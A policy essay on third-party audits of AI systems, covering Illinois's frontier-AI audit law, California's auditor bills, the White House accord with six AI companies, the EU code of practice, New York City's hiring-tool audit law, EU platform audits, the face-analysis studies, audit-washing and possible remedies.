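As enacted, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires an audit only of compliance with "this Section", which covers the developer's safety framework, its published reports on new models, the summaries it sends the state about risks from internal use, and the honesty of its public statements. The duty to report serious incidents within 72 hours is in a different section, so the auditor need not check whether the company reported every incident it should have. The auditor would still see something of how the company handles incidents, because the framework has to describe it. Lawyers' summaries by the firm Cooley and by Levi and colleagues describe the audit more broadly, as one of compliance with the Act.

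Under the Act, neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the developer may not make payment, or its amount, depend on the audit's result. The Act doesn't define "financial interest". If the term means only shares, a consultancy that designed the developer's biology filters could later audit them. If it also includes fees for other work, most large accounting firms might be unable to take the job. The auditor's staff only have to disclose their conflicts of interest. The Act sets no cooling-off period and doesn't limit how much of an auditor's income can come from one client.

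The developer also chooses its auditor, which was the central fault in Gujarat's old system. From 2027, Illinois will charge large developers a fee, split among them pro rata, to cover the cost of running the Act. The state could have avoided this fault cheaply by assigning auditors itself and paying them from the same fee.

The access rule is stronger. The auditor must receive all materials reasonably necessary for the work, including unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the Act. The developer can require auditors to read documents on its premises and can restrict note-taking and copying. But the rule refers to "materials" and doesn't mention querying a model or interviewing staff, so a developer could argue that it doesn't cover access to the model itself. An Illinois auditor might then read more internal documents than an AAL-1 evaluator does but run fewer tests.

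The report must include:

- whether the developer has "substantially complied", with an explanation of any material deviation and recommendations for improvement
- a detailed assessment of internal controls, including whether the senior people responsible have real authority
- the audit's methods and the kinds of information the auditor reviewed
- the names of the people involved, and any conflicts of interest
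- the lead auditor's signature

After receiving the auditor's report, the developer has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy, and to send the redacted copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. The Act sets no deadline for the auditor to finish the report. The developer must describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as secrecy allows. The state can ask for access to the report, but the Act allows redactions there too. METR compared the full and redacted versions of Anthropic's risk report, but nobody outside the company has a clear right to do this with an auditor's report under the Act.

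Only the attorney general can sue a developer for failing to have an audit. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Brundage and colleagues estimate that a moderate-assurance audit costs $1 million or more, so a company that skipped its first audit might pay little more in fines than it saved. Embarrassment is probably a stronger deterrent than the fines, since customers and insurers would notice a missing report.

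### What an Illinois audit can prove

The Act supplies a threshold for "serious" and a baseline for "adds", two of the details missing from the invented developer's claim about biological risk. Illinois defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of contributing to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition excludes information that people can find in similar form from a source other than an AI model, so the baseline is roughly what someone could find with a search engine and a library.

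The Act requires each developer to set its own thresholds for dangerous abilities but doesn't specify how high they can be. Suppose one company's framework forbids releasing a model that raises novices' success rate on a laboratory task by more than 10 percentage points, and the company releases a model that raises it by 6. A second company sets its limit at 40 points and releases a model that raises the rate by 35. If both ran their trials properly and got the approvals they had promised, an auditor could truthfully find that both had substantially complied.

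Such an audit can therefore show whether a company keeps its promises. It could confirm that the trial took place, that managers saw the real results before they approved the release, and that nobody changed the threshold afterwards to fit the score. If the framework promises filters on every route to the model, the audit could also find a gap like the one in Anthropic's contractor traffic. A developer may weaken its framework, but it has to publish the change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

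The audited section also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, which might bring the auditor closer to assessing safety itself. If the developer announces that its model adds no serious biological risk, an auditor checking compliance with the whole section would have to judge whether the evidence supports that claim. The Act excuses statements that were reasonable and made in good faith, so an honest mistake based on a weak experiment would pass, but an overconfident press release might not. How much this provision matters will depend on whether auditors treat it as part of their job or concentrate on paperwork, which is easier to check.

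Readers also won't know how sure the auditor is. The Act requires auditors to follow "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" but doesn't specify whether they must provide limited or reasonable assurance, so two auditors could write "substantially complied" after very different amounts of work.

### California's rules for auditors

California has set rules for AI auditors but doesn't require anyone to hire them. The governor signed its two laws on the subject on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813, gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to decide how an auditor can qualify as an independent verification organization (IVO). The agency must consider whether applicants have enough technical expertise, manage their conflicts of interest and are free of control by the companies they assess. An IVO may accept payment from those companies "at reasonable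 market rates", as long as the payment doesn't depend on the result. The law explicitly does not require developers or users of AI to hire an IVO.

Applicants propose their own benchmarks and methods, and the agency decides whether to designate them as IVOs. Each IVO must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods, governance and funding, but the law doesn't require anyone to publish an IVO's findings.

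In court, the fact that an audit followed an identified standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim for harm. The Business Software Alliance (2026), a trade group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, objected that this could make voluntary audits expected, because companies would want the evidence in case they were sued. It also complained that the bill didn't explain how a standard becomes "identified", and the final text doesn't either. The pressure to get audited seems to me a merit of the law, though, since a voluntary scheme would achieve nothing if companies had no reason to join.

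AB 1405 is stricter. It defines a "covered" audit as one that assesses the controls an AI system needs in order to comply with state law, and from 1 January 2029 only registered auditors may sell or perform one. The bill's text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires registered auditors to:

- refuse to audit systems or controls that they designed, built or ran
- refuse any audit where a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence
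- keep anyone off the audit who, in the past 12 months, worked for the auditee with material responsibility for the matter under audit
- state in the report what they could not examine, including gaps in the access they had
- keep their records for ten years, and not retaliate against employees who report misconduct

The rule against auditing one's own work closes the loophole in Illinois's law, and the duty to report gaps in access is among the most useful provisions in these laws. Registration is weak evidence that an auditor is competent, because the agency doesn't test applicants. An auditor registers by paying a fee and supplying details such as its procedures and any certifications it holds. The agency can remove an auditor for misconduct, but a bad auditor may complete several audits before anyone complains. Licensed accountants can instead follow their own profession's rules on reports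 and independence.

The auditor doesn't have to give its report to anyone but the company it audits. If the company shows the report to nobody else, the work isn't assurance in the accountants' sense. The definition of a covered audit probably excludes purely advisory work, such as METR's reviews or a university's test of a sepsis alert, unless the client needs that work to comply with a state law.

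### What California dropped

SB 813 began as a very different bill. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the March 2025 version, under which the attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI systems, and a certificate would have protected developers from lawsuits. The bill's sponsor, an organisation called Fathom, told the committee that it was one of only a handful of bodies likely to qualify.

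The protection shrank in stages. Suppose a patient dies after a sepsis alert fails to go off, and the family sues the vendor, which had the alert certified or audited.

| Version | What the certificate or audit would do for the vendor |
|---|---|
| March 2025 | It is a complete defence, unless the vendor's misconduct was intentional |
| May 2025 | The court presumes that the vendor took reasonable care, and the family has to prove otherwise |
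| September 2026, as enacted | The court may weigh the audit along with all the other evidence |

The California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) describes the second version of the bill, which rightly dropped the full defence. The Judiciary Committee points out in its analysis that immunity weakens the reason to be careful and leaves injured people to bear the loss themselves. The full defence would also have made the self-interest threat much worse, because certifiers would have been selling protection from lawsuits, and developers would have looked for whoever sold it on the easiest terms. The bill let the attorney general remove a certifier if a system it had approved caused significant harm, but this would not have protected the first people harmed.

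Legislators also dropped the bill's standards. By July 2026 it would have created a state commission to write two sets of standards, a minimum for legal compliance and an advanced level for the best systems. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's objection that seven commissioners could not know enough about health care, finance, transport and every other field using AI. The objection is fair, but specialist working groups could have addressed it. On 24 August legislators instead removed the commission and its standards and kept the working groups.

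Earlier versions of AB 1405 barred auditors from working for a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final law forbids them to seek, discuss or accept a job there only while the audit is under way, so they can apply as soon as it ends. Earlier versions also barred auditors from auditing any company that had employed them in the previous 12 months. The final law applies this only to people who worked on the matter under audit. That change is sensible in such a small field, because having worked in a company's payroll department, for example, doesn't compromise someone's audit of its biology filters. The shorter ban on taking jobs is harder to defend, because the hope of a job affects an auditor's judgement before the job begins.

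Audit requirements have had the least success in becoming law. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection found in July 2026 that none had yet become law in California, despite many attempts. An earlier version of SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers, required an annual audit much like the one Illinois adopted. SB 503, on bias in health care AI, would have made developers submit their systems to outside auditors, and a law on companion chatbots had a similar clause. All three lost these clauses during the legislative process. New York legislators also removed an audit clause from an early version of the RAISE Act, the state's frontier AI law.

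Business groups have offered two main reasons for opposing these bills. In a letter against AB 1405, the Chamber of Commerce and three technology associations argued that AI auditing had no proper standards and no framework for holding auditors to account. A year later, the Business Software Alliance argued that California should not set up such a framework yet, because the state had not decided which uses of AI needed an audit. Each argument is reasonable, but a legislature that accepted both would never start, because requiring audits and setting up a framework for auditors would each have to wait for the other.

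Illinois will in effect require the audits, while California will set criteria for IVOs and open a registry. Illinois developers must start hiring auditors in January 2028, the same month California's criteria are due and a year before its registry has to open. The first Illinois auditors will therefore have to show their "demonstrated competence" without California's criteria or registry.

### The White House accord

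On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. The companies promised to monitor their models' risks, set up internal controls, have independent auditors assess whether the controls work, and have an independent board committee oversee the findings (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

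The accord had no dates until December, when the companies agreed to a timetable with the administration's AI task force. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the deadlines:

- By 31 December 2026, each company forms an internal safety team, hires an external auditor and announces a plan for technical safety controls.
- By 31 January 2027, it has minimum internal standards for those controls and aims to hold a meeting of the board committee to review compliance.

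The order is odd because each company has to hire its auditor a month before it has to have the standards that the auditor would presumably apply. That could work well if the auditor used the month to criticise the draft standards, although an auditor who helped to write them would be reviewing its own work. The board committees may also meet before any auditor has found anything, because the timetable doesn't say when the audits must end.

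Faisal (2026) notes in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31* that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline. A company that falsely told customers it had been audited might break consumer protection law, but one that hired no auditor would have broken only a promise to the president. That promise may still influence the companies while the government is paying attention, because all six want its goodwill. The deadlines are also public, so reporters can ask each company in January whom it hired.

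The more serious complaint is that almost anyone could be the auditor. Desai points out that the accord doesn't define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could keep the commitment by giving biosecurity specialists three months with its unreleased models, or by paying a consultancy to read its policies for a week. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of business ties before the work starts, and independent quality reviews of the auditors. Her auditing firm would benefit from such rules, but the timetable does not resolve her objection.

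The companies could do so themselves by adopting stricter rules than the accord's, such as those in AEF-1. California's rules for registered auditors would be a better template because they also forbid auditors to review their own work.

### The EU code of practice

Frontier developers in the EU have binding duties, including testing models that pose systemic risk, instead of a conformity assessment. They can show that they meet these duties by following a voluntary code of practice that the Commission published in July 2025.

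The code requires signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test these models in addition to their own staff. A developer can skip the outside test if the model is similar enough to one already shown to be safe, or if it has searched for qualified evaluators and found none. The second exception is realistic, given how few evaluators exist, but it gives developers a reason not to search hard. The code requires tests of the model rather than an audit of the company, which is nearly the reverse of Illinois's law. An evaluator under the code might discover that a model gives dangerous help with a pathogen without learning whether the company followed its own release policy, while an Illinois auditor might learn only whether the company followed its policy.

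According to Cooley, Vietnam's AI law requires audits and independent testing of high-risk systems before they go into use and again after significant changes.

### Federal proposals

In June 2026, US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which would combine the two approaches. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, each large frontier developer would have to retain one twice a year.

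The draft is better than the Illinois law in three ways. The IVO would judge whether the developer's framework is adequate as well as whether the developer follows it, so the company with the 40-point limit could fail. The developer would have to provide staff and records as well as documents. Although the developer would still hire its own IVO, the IVO's results would also go to the Center, which could refer problems to the attorney general and suspend a careless IVO's licence. The public would learn less than in Illinois, since the Center would publish only periodic summaries of the combined findings.

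If a federal law like this passes, it could replace the Illinois audit. Illinois lets developers comply with a federal rule instead if that rule is at least as strict and requires audits of both risk assessment and incident reporting. The Illinois audit does not cover incident reporting.

Anthropic published its own proposal the same month. It includes the same ban on financial interests but would have the evaluator say more in public. Besides stating any disagreement with the developer's risk report, the evaluator would judge whether the report's analysis was rigorous and its redactions justified. The evaluator would have to protect confidential information but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about the developer's conduct during the review. Anthropic also wants the government to explore licences for evaluators and to provide public or pooled funding, so that they don't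 depend on any one developer.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued in an essay at the time for going further. He proposed that qualified third parties test powerful models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed, much as aviation regulators can ground an aircraft.

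The comparison with aviation is limited because regulators know far more about why aircraft crash than anyone knows about which test scores predict a biological attack. A rule that blocks models on the basis of weak tests would sometimes stop safe models and give dangerous ones the government's approval. Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome. It already lets METR review its risk reports, so a review requirement would burden it less than a rival that has never allowed outside review. Outside review is still useful when the tests are uncertain, but both concerns are reasons to start with published opinions and to block releases only on the basis of tests that have proved reliable.

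Technology companies' main objection to state schemes is that they will conflict. TechNet, a trade association, pointed to a proposal for IVOs in Ohio and a pilot in Connecticut, each with its own assumptions. State laws on frontier AI conflict less than this suggests. MultiState's *State AI Safety Laws Expand as Illinois Adopts Third-Party Oversight* describes the Illinois, California and New York laws as nearly identical apart from the audit, and reports that OpenAI has endorsed them as the basis of a de facto national standard. One thorough audit could probably satisfy Illinois and also be useful in a California court. The greater danger for developers is that the audit report could be used against them. Cooley warns that it could guide regulators or become evidence in a lawsuit, and advises companies to review the role of legal privilege in their audits. Privilege, which keeps communications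 with lawyers confidential, could protect frank internal discussion of a fault. It could also let a company withhold documents that the auditor needs, and the Illinois Act has no rule on whether privilege or the auditor's need should prevail.

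## Whether audits change behaviour

An audit's findings reduce harm only if the auditor finds a real flaw and reports it, and someone with power over the system believes the report and gets the flaw fixed. Even an excellent test achieves little if a later step fails. If each of these four steps worked 70 per cent of the time, only about a quarter of flaws would be fixed.

The audit of American Airlines' booking program led to change because it convinced a regulator, although the company did not give in. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, regulations eventually addressed the program's bias towards the airline's own flights.

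Audits can also change behaviour before they happen, if a company fixes problems because it expects to be audited. That effect may not last. Raji and colleagues cite a study of 205 English hospitals in which patients rated the wards cleaner during periods when inspections took place.

### New York City's hiring law

In July 2023 New York City became the first place in the world to enforce a requirement for bias audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, which the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection explains in its guide *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), covers software that substantially assists or replaces human judgement in hiring or promotion. Employers must get an independent audit of the tool every year, post a summary online, and notify candidates who live in the city at least ten business days before using the tool on them.

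The audit consists mostly of calculating an "impact ratio" for each sex and racial group, which is the share of that group the tool selects divided by the share for the group with the highest selection rate. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.8, which is exactly the four-fifths threshold. The law doesn't require an employer to act on a low ratio, although other laws against discrimination still apply. It relies on applicants to avoid unfair employers and on other agencies to notice them.

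In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues (2024, *Null Compliance*) had 155 students look for these documents as a job seeker might, searching the websites of 391 employers for up to 30 minutes each. The students and researchers found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit.

A missing audit does not prove that an employer broke the law, even though these numbers look bad. The law applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Two employers could use the same software and only one might need an audit, depending on how much weight each gives the score. Outsiders can't see that weighting. An employer might also not use such software, or might have posted its audit where nobody could find it. Wright and colleagues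 call this "null compliance", meaning that the public can count the employers who comply but not those who don't.

Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' emails, 23 said the law didn't apply to them. One said it had complied by choosing not to use its tools for New York jobs. That is a change in behaviour, but it's unclear whether applicants benefited, because no law requires an audit of the human reviewers who replaced the tools.

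Some employers may have hidden bad results. Only 9 of the 386 impact ratios in the published reports were below 0.8, the threshold for the four-fifths rule, yet auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools, perhaps most, fail that rule. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then didn't post it. Hiding a bad audit can be cheaper than publishing it, because the maximum fine for one continuing violation is $547,500 a year, while a published ratio of 0.6 could become evidence in a much more expensive discrimination case.

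### What the published audits were worth

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected every audit they could find up to November 2024, 116 in total across 44 reports. Fifty-three per cent included at least one ratio below 0.8. This conflicts with the earlier finding less than it seems to, because an audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be counted here. It also shows that some employers published unflattering results. However, the researchers knew of no enforcement action under the law, and the law did not require those employers to change their tools.

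Many of the audits could not have found much bias. About 16 per cent of the reports used artificial "test data" instead of real applicants' records, and some auditors produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores are the same on average for every group, so this method can't detect bias in the tool. The city had set no requirements for test data.

Missing data were a more common problem, as auditors didn't know the race or sex of some applicants in 83 per cent of the audits. Suppose a tool selects 45 of 100 applicants known to be Black and half of the white applicants, giving a ratio of 0.9. Another 40 applicants did not state their race. If all 40 were Black and the tool rejected them, the true selection rate for Black applicants would be 45 ÷ 140, or 32 per cent, and the ratio would be 0.64. If it selected them all, the ratio would be 1.21. Gerchick and colleagues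 calculated such limits for the published ratios and found that 70 per cent could be below 0.8. They accept that the assumption behind these limits is extreme. When they assumed instead that the missing applicants resembled the known ones, the figure was 28 per cent.

The law also lets auditors pool data from several employers, which can hide bias in particular jobs. Pymetrics' overall figures looked reassuring, but Bommasani and colleagues found that about 26 per cent of applications from Black candidates were for positions where the software had an adverse impact on Black candidates.

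### The comptroller's review

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called the city's enforcement of its AI hiring law "ineffective". City staff had found one problem in the published audits of 32 companies. The comptroller's staff examined the same audits and found at least 17 potential violations, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city's reviewers had not used their own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

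Hoodline (2026) reported that the city mostly waited for complaints and received only two about hiring tools in the two years under review. The city's phone line was part of the reason, as three-quarters of the comptroller's test calls never reached the right department and one caller was told to complain to the employer. Applicants also seldom know that software rejected them, so the city should not have taken the low number of complaints as a sign that employers were complying.

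Mayuga (2025), in *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*, told the city council that the department was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources when the law passed. Timko and Schmidt, in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, report that the department accepted ten of the comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to research why complaints were so rare, to look for violations that no one had complained about, or to investigate fully the violations the comptroller had flagged. These were probably the most important recommendations. Timko and Schmidt's firm sells these audits and would gain from stricter enforcement, but their account of the findings matches DLA Piper's.

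Enforcement may improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) describes a department with more money and staff, a new research division, and a commissioner who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The law firm advises companies to list their automated hiring tools now. Nobody can yet tell whether stronger enforcement will produce better audits or fairer hiring.

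Other states have copied only parts of the law. *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (Cunningham and Witt, 2026) explains that Connecticut drew on it for rules that start in October 2027, but these require notices instead of audits. Since January 2026, Illinois has forbidden employers to use AI that has a discriminatory effect. Illinois therefore attaches a legal consequence to discriminatory effects, which New York City's law does not, but it does not require the yearly audit that might reveal a violation.

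### Platform audits under the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest online platforms and search engines to have an independent audit at least once a year. According to *Law and the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the auditor must reach a "reasonable level of assurance", the higher of the two levels accountants use. The Act's rule on reporting results, reproduced in *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), is much better than New York City's. The auditor must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative" and, unless it is fully positive, recommend specific measures and a timetable.

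Large accounting firms did much of the first round of platform audits, published in late 2024. EY audited Facebook and Instagram and KPMG audited TikTok, according to *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026). *Doing Audits Right?* (2025) also lists audits of Google Search, YouTube, Pinterest and Snapchat. Raji and colleagues objected to the original proposal because it counted auditors as independent even though the platform would choose and pay them.

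*Beyond the Checkbox* examines only four reports, too few to show how often platforms fail their obligations. Even a full count of negative opinions would be hard to interpret, because a platform might receive the same negative opinion for publishing a document late as for barely considering the risks to children.

The depth and consistency of audits probably vary with the obligation. Two auditors should agree on whether a platform offers a feed that isn't based on profiling, but they could easily disagree about whether it has done enough to reduce the risks its recommendations create. Raji and colleagues complained that the proposal gave auditors little guidance on how to turn its broad terms into specific expectations, and that no auditor could cover an entire large platform alone. The Commission has since added detailed rules on how to audit, but reasonable assurance about a platform's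 effect on society still seems very ambitious. Outsiders work from public versions of audit reports with confidential material removed, which makes it difficult to judge an audit's depth.

There is no good evidence yet that these audits have made the platforms safer. The Commission can act on a bad report, but its own investigations also put pressure on the same companies, so a study would have to separate their effect from that of the audits.

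### The face-analysis audits

The most encouraging example is an older audit by outsiders. In *Gender Shades* (2018), Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. They reported that products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Face++ made far more mistakes on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men. In *Actionable Auditing* (2019), Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini tested the three companies again, along with Amazon and Kairos, which the first study had not named. The three named companies had released new versions with much smaller gaps. Amazon's and Kairos's products made more mistakes on darker-skinned women than those new versions did.

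*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) cites this work as proof that public audits "meaningfully change vendor behavior". That is plausible, but the comparison can't prove it. It covers only five companies, and the named ones were not chosen at random. Amazon and Kairos were not in the first test, so there is no way to tell whether they were improving too. The named companies might have updated their products anyway, as Epic was already doing before the critical Michigan study. They could also have tuned their software to a test they now knew about.

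Still, this audit had clear advantages over New York City's. It expressed the flaw in a few numbers that journalists and customers could understand, and the companies had reputations to protect and could fix the problem themselves with better training data. But a more accurate product can still do harm if its owner uses it for a bad purpose. *Counterfactual Bias Testing* also notes that researchers usually build such audits by hand and run them only once, so a vendor may face little pressure after the first round of publicity.

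### Audit-washing

Audit-washing means using a weak or narrow audit to make a product or company look safer than the audit can show. Raji and colleagues give the example of Clearview AI, which advertised its facial recognition as "100% accurate" across demographic groups, according to a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. The claim did not address the legal actions over how Clearview obtained people's photographs. HireVue, which sells hiring software, commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and publicity, and required people to sign a confidentiality agreement before reading it.

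One vendor audited under New York City's law wrote that the audit had ensured that its screening features "are not influenced by any biases", but the public version of the audit didn't give the number of applicants in each group. Gerchick and colleagues also describe an auditor that declared that tools had "passed" even when it lacked demographic data for most applicants. They found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool on anything.

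The clearest sign of audit-washing is a public claim that goes beyond what the auditor tested. A narrow scope alone isn't evidence of it. A six-month test of a sepsis alert at one hospital is narrow, but it would be very useful to that hospital. It becomes audit-washing when the vendor tells other hospitals that the product is "independently proven".

The reasons for the narrow scope matter too. It is reasonable to leave out children because the hospital treats very few, but not to leave out night shifts because the vendor knows that alerts arrive late at night. It also matters whether a bad result would have been published. A company that waits for the result before deciding whether to publish can quietly drop a bad report and advertise a good one. An honest company can rule this out by agreeing to publish before the work starts.

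By these tests, the Northeastern team's audit of Pymetrics was honest, because the team disclosed its terms and omissions. But the company would be audit-washing if it cited the audit as proof that its software treated real applicants fairly, even though the auditors had done nothing wrong. Auditors should therefore reserve the right to correct a client's claims in public.

### Remedies

Public reports help only if people can find and compare them. Gerchick and colleagues spent hundreds of hours searching for audits, and found that some organisations had replaced last year's report with this year's at the same web address. The researchers recommend a central public archive, a standard format and a version number for each tool. These measures are cheap and would work for almost any audit law, including Illinois's law on frontier developers. But an archive won't include audits that nobody submits,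 so auditors should also register each audit when it starts, as CHAI's laboratories could have done.

Re-checking a sample has the best evidence. Back-checks were part of the package that made Gujarat's pollution auditors more truthful. Raji and colleagues cite a finance study in which auditors whom the US oversight board could inspect did better work than those it was not allowed to inspect. New York's comptroller has shown that re-reading 32 sets of documents can reveal a lot if the reader knows what to look for.

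The fewer audits a regulator re-checks, the larger the fine for a bad audit has to be to deter cheating. Suppose an auditor saves $20,000 by skipping the real measurements, and the regulator re-checks one audit in five. If a re-check always exposes the cheating, the expected fine exceeds the saving only when the fine is above $100,000. If re-checks miss half the cheating, the fine has to be above $200,000.

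Lawsuits can also penalise auditors for poor work, but they are slower, as the women with PIP breast implants discovered. Lawsuits also need a clear standard; an auditor who used random numbers in New York City could argue that the city had never forbidden it. Liability may still deter the worst work, but it could also lead auditors to promise less and test less. Suspending an auditor after a failed re-check is quicker and easier to do fairly.

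People outside the company can find faults that no auditor thought to look for. Research cited by Raji and colleagues found that complaints about American nursing homes predicted their later inspection results. But residents of poorer and minority neighbourhoods were less likely to report problems with their streets, so a regulator that relies on complaints may overlook the people most at risk. Outsiders also need legal protection because companies sometimes retaliate, as Clearview did when it subpoenaed civil society groups that had scrutinised it. A sensible law would protect good-faith testing and reporting, including by employees, but not the publication of patients' records or instructions for making a pathogen. It should also give the regulator a deadline to reply, so that reports are not ignored.

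None of these remedies makes a company repair its system. The law has to specify what must happen after a bad result. New York City could require an employer with a ratio below 0.8 to justify it or change the tool within 90 days, then have the tool audited again. But employers would then have even more reason to hide bad results or adjust the data to get a ratio just above 0.8, so a firm threshold also needs re-checks.

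### Frontier developers

There is no evidence on whether audits of frontier developers reduce harm or make a catastrophe less likely. Some audits have changed documents and procedures, as METR's reviews did at Anthropic. In those cases, someone with the power to make the changes believed the auditor and acted.

It may never be practical to measure directly whether audits reduce severe incidents. If six companies each had a 1 per cent chance of a severe incident every year, there would be one about every 17 years on average. If audits halved the risk, there would be one about every 33 years, and it would take many decades to notice the difference. The companies that have accepted audits also did so voluntarily, and may have been more careful to begin with.

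Researchers can instead measure earlier steps, such as the share of an auditor's findings that the company fixes by an agreed date, with a second test to confirm each repair. They could also track how long serious gaps, such as the one in Anthropic's biology filters, stay open. A falling number of findings would be weaker evidence, because the auditor might be looking less hard.

Illinois could learn more about whether its audits change behaviour if it planned a test before 2028. All the large developers will come under the rule at once, which leaves no similar companies outside it for comparison. But the state could randomly choose which controls each auditor examines most closely in the first year, such as biology controls at one company and cybersecurity controls at another. A separate team could then test both sets at every company. The results would be rough with so few companies, but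 they would be the first evidence of this kind.
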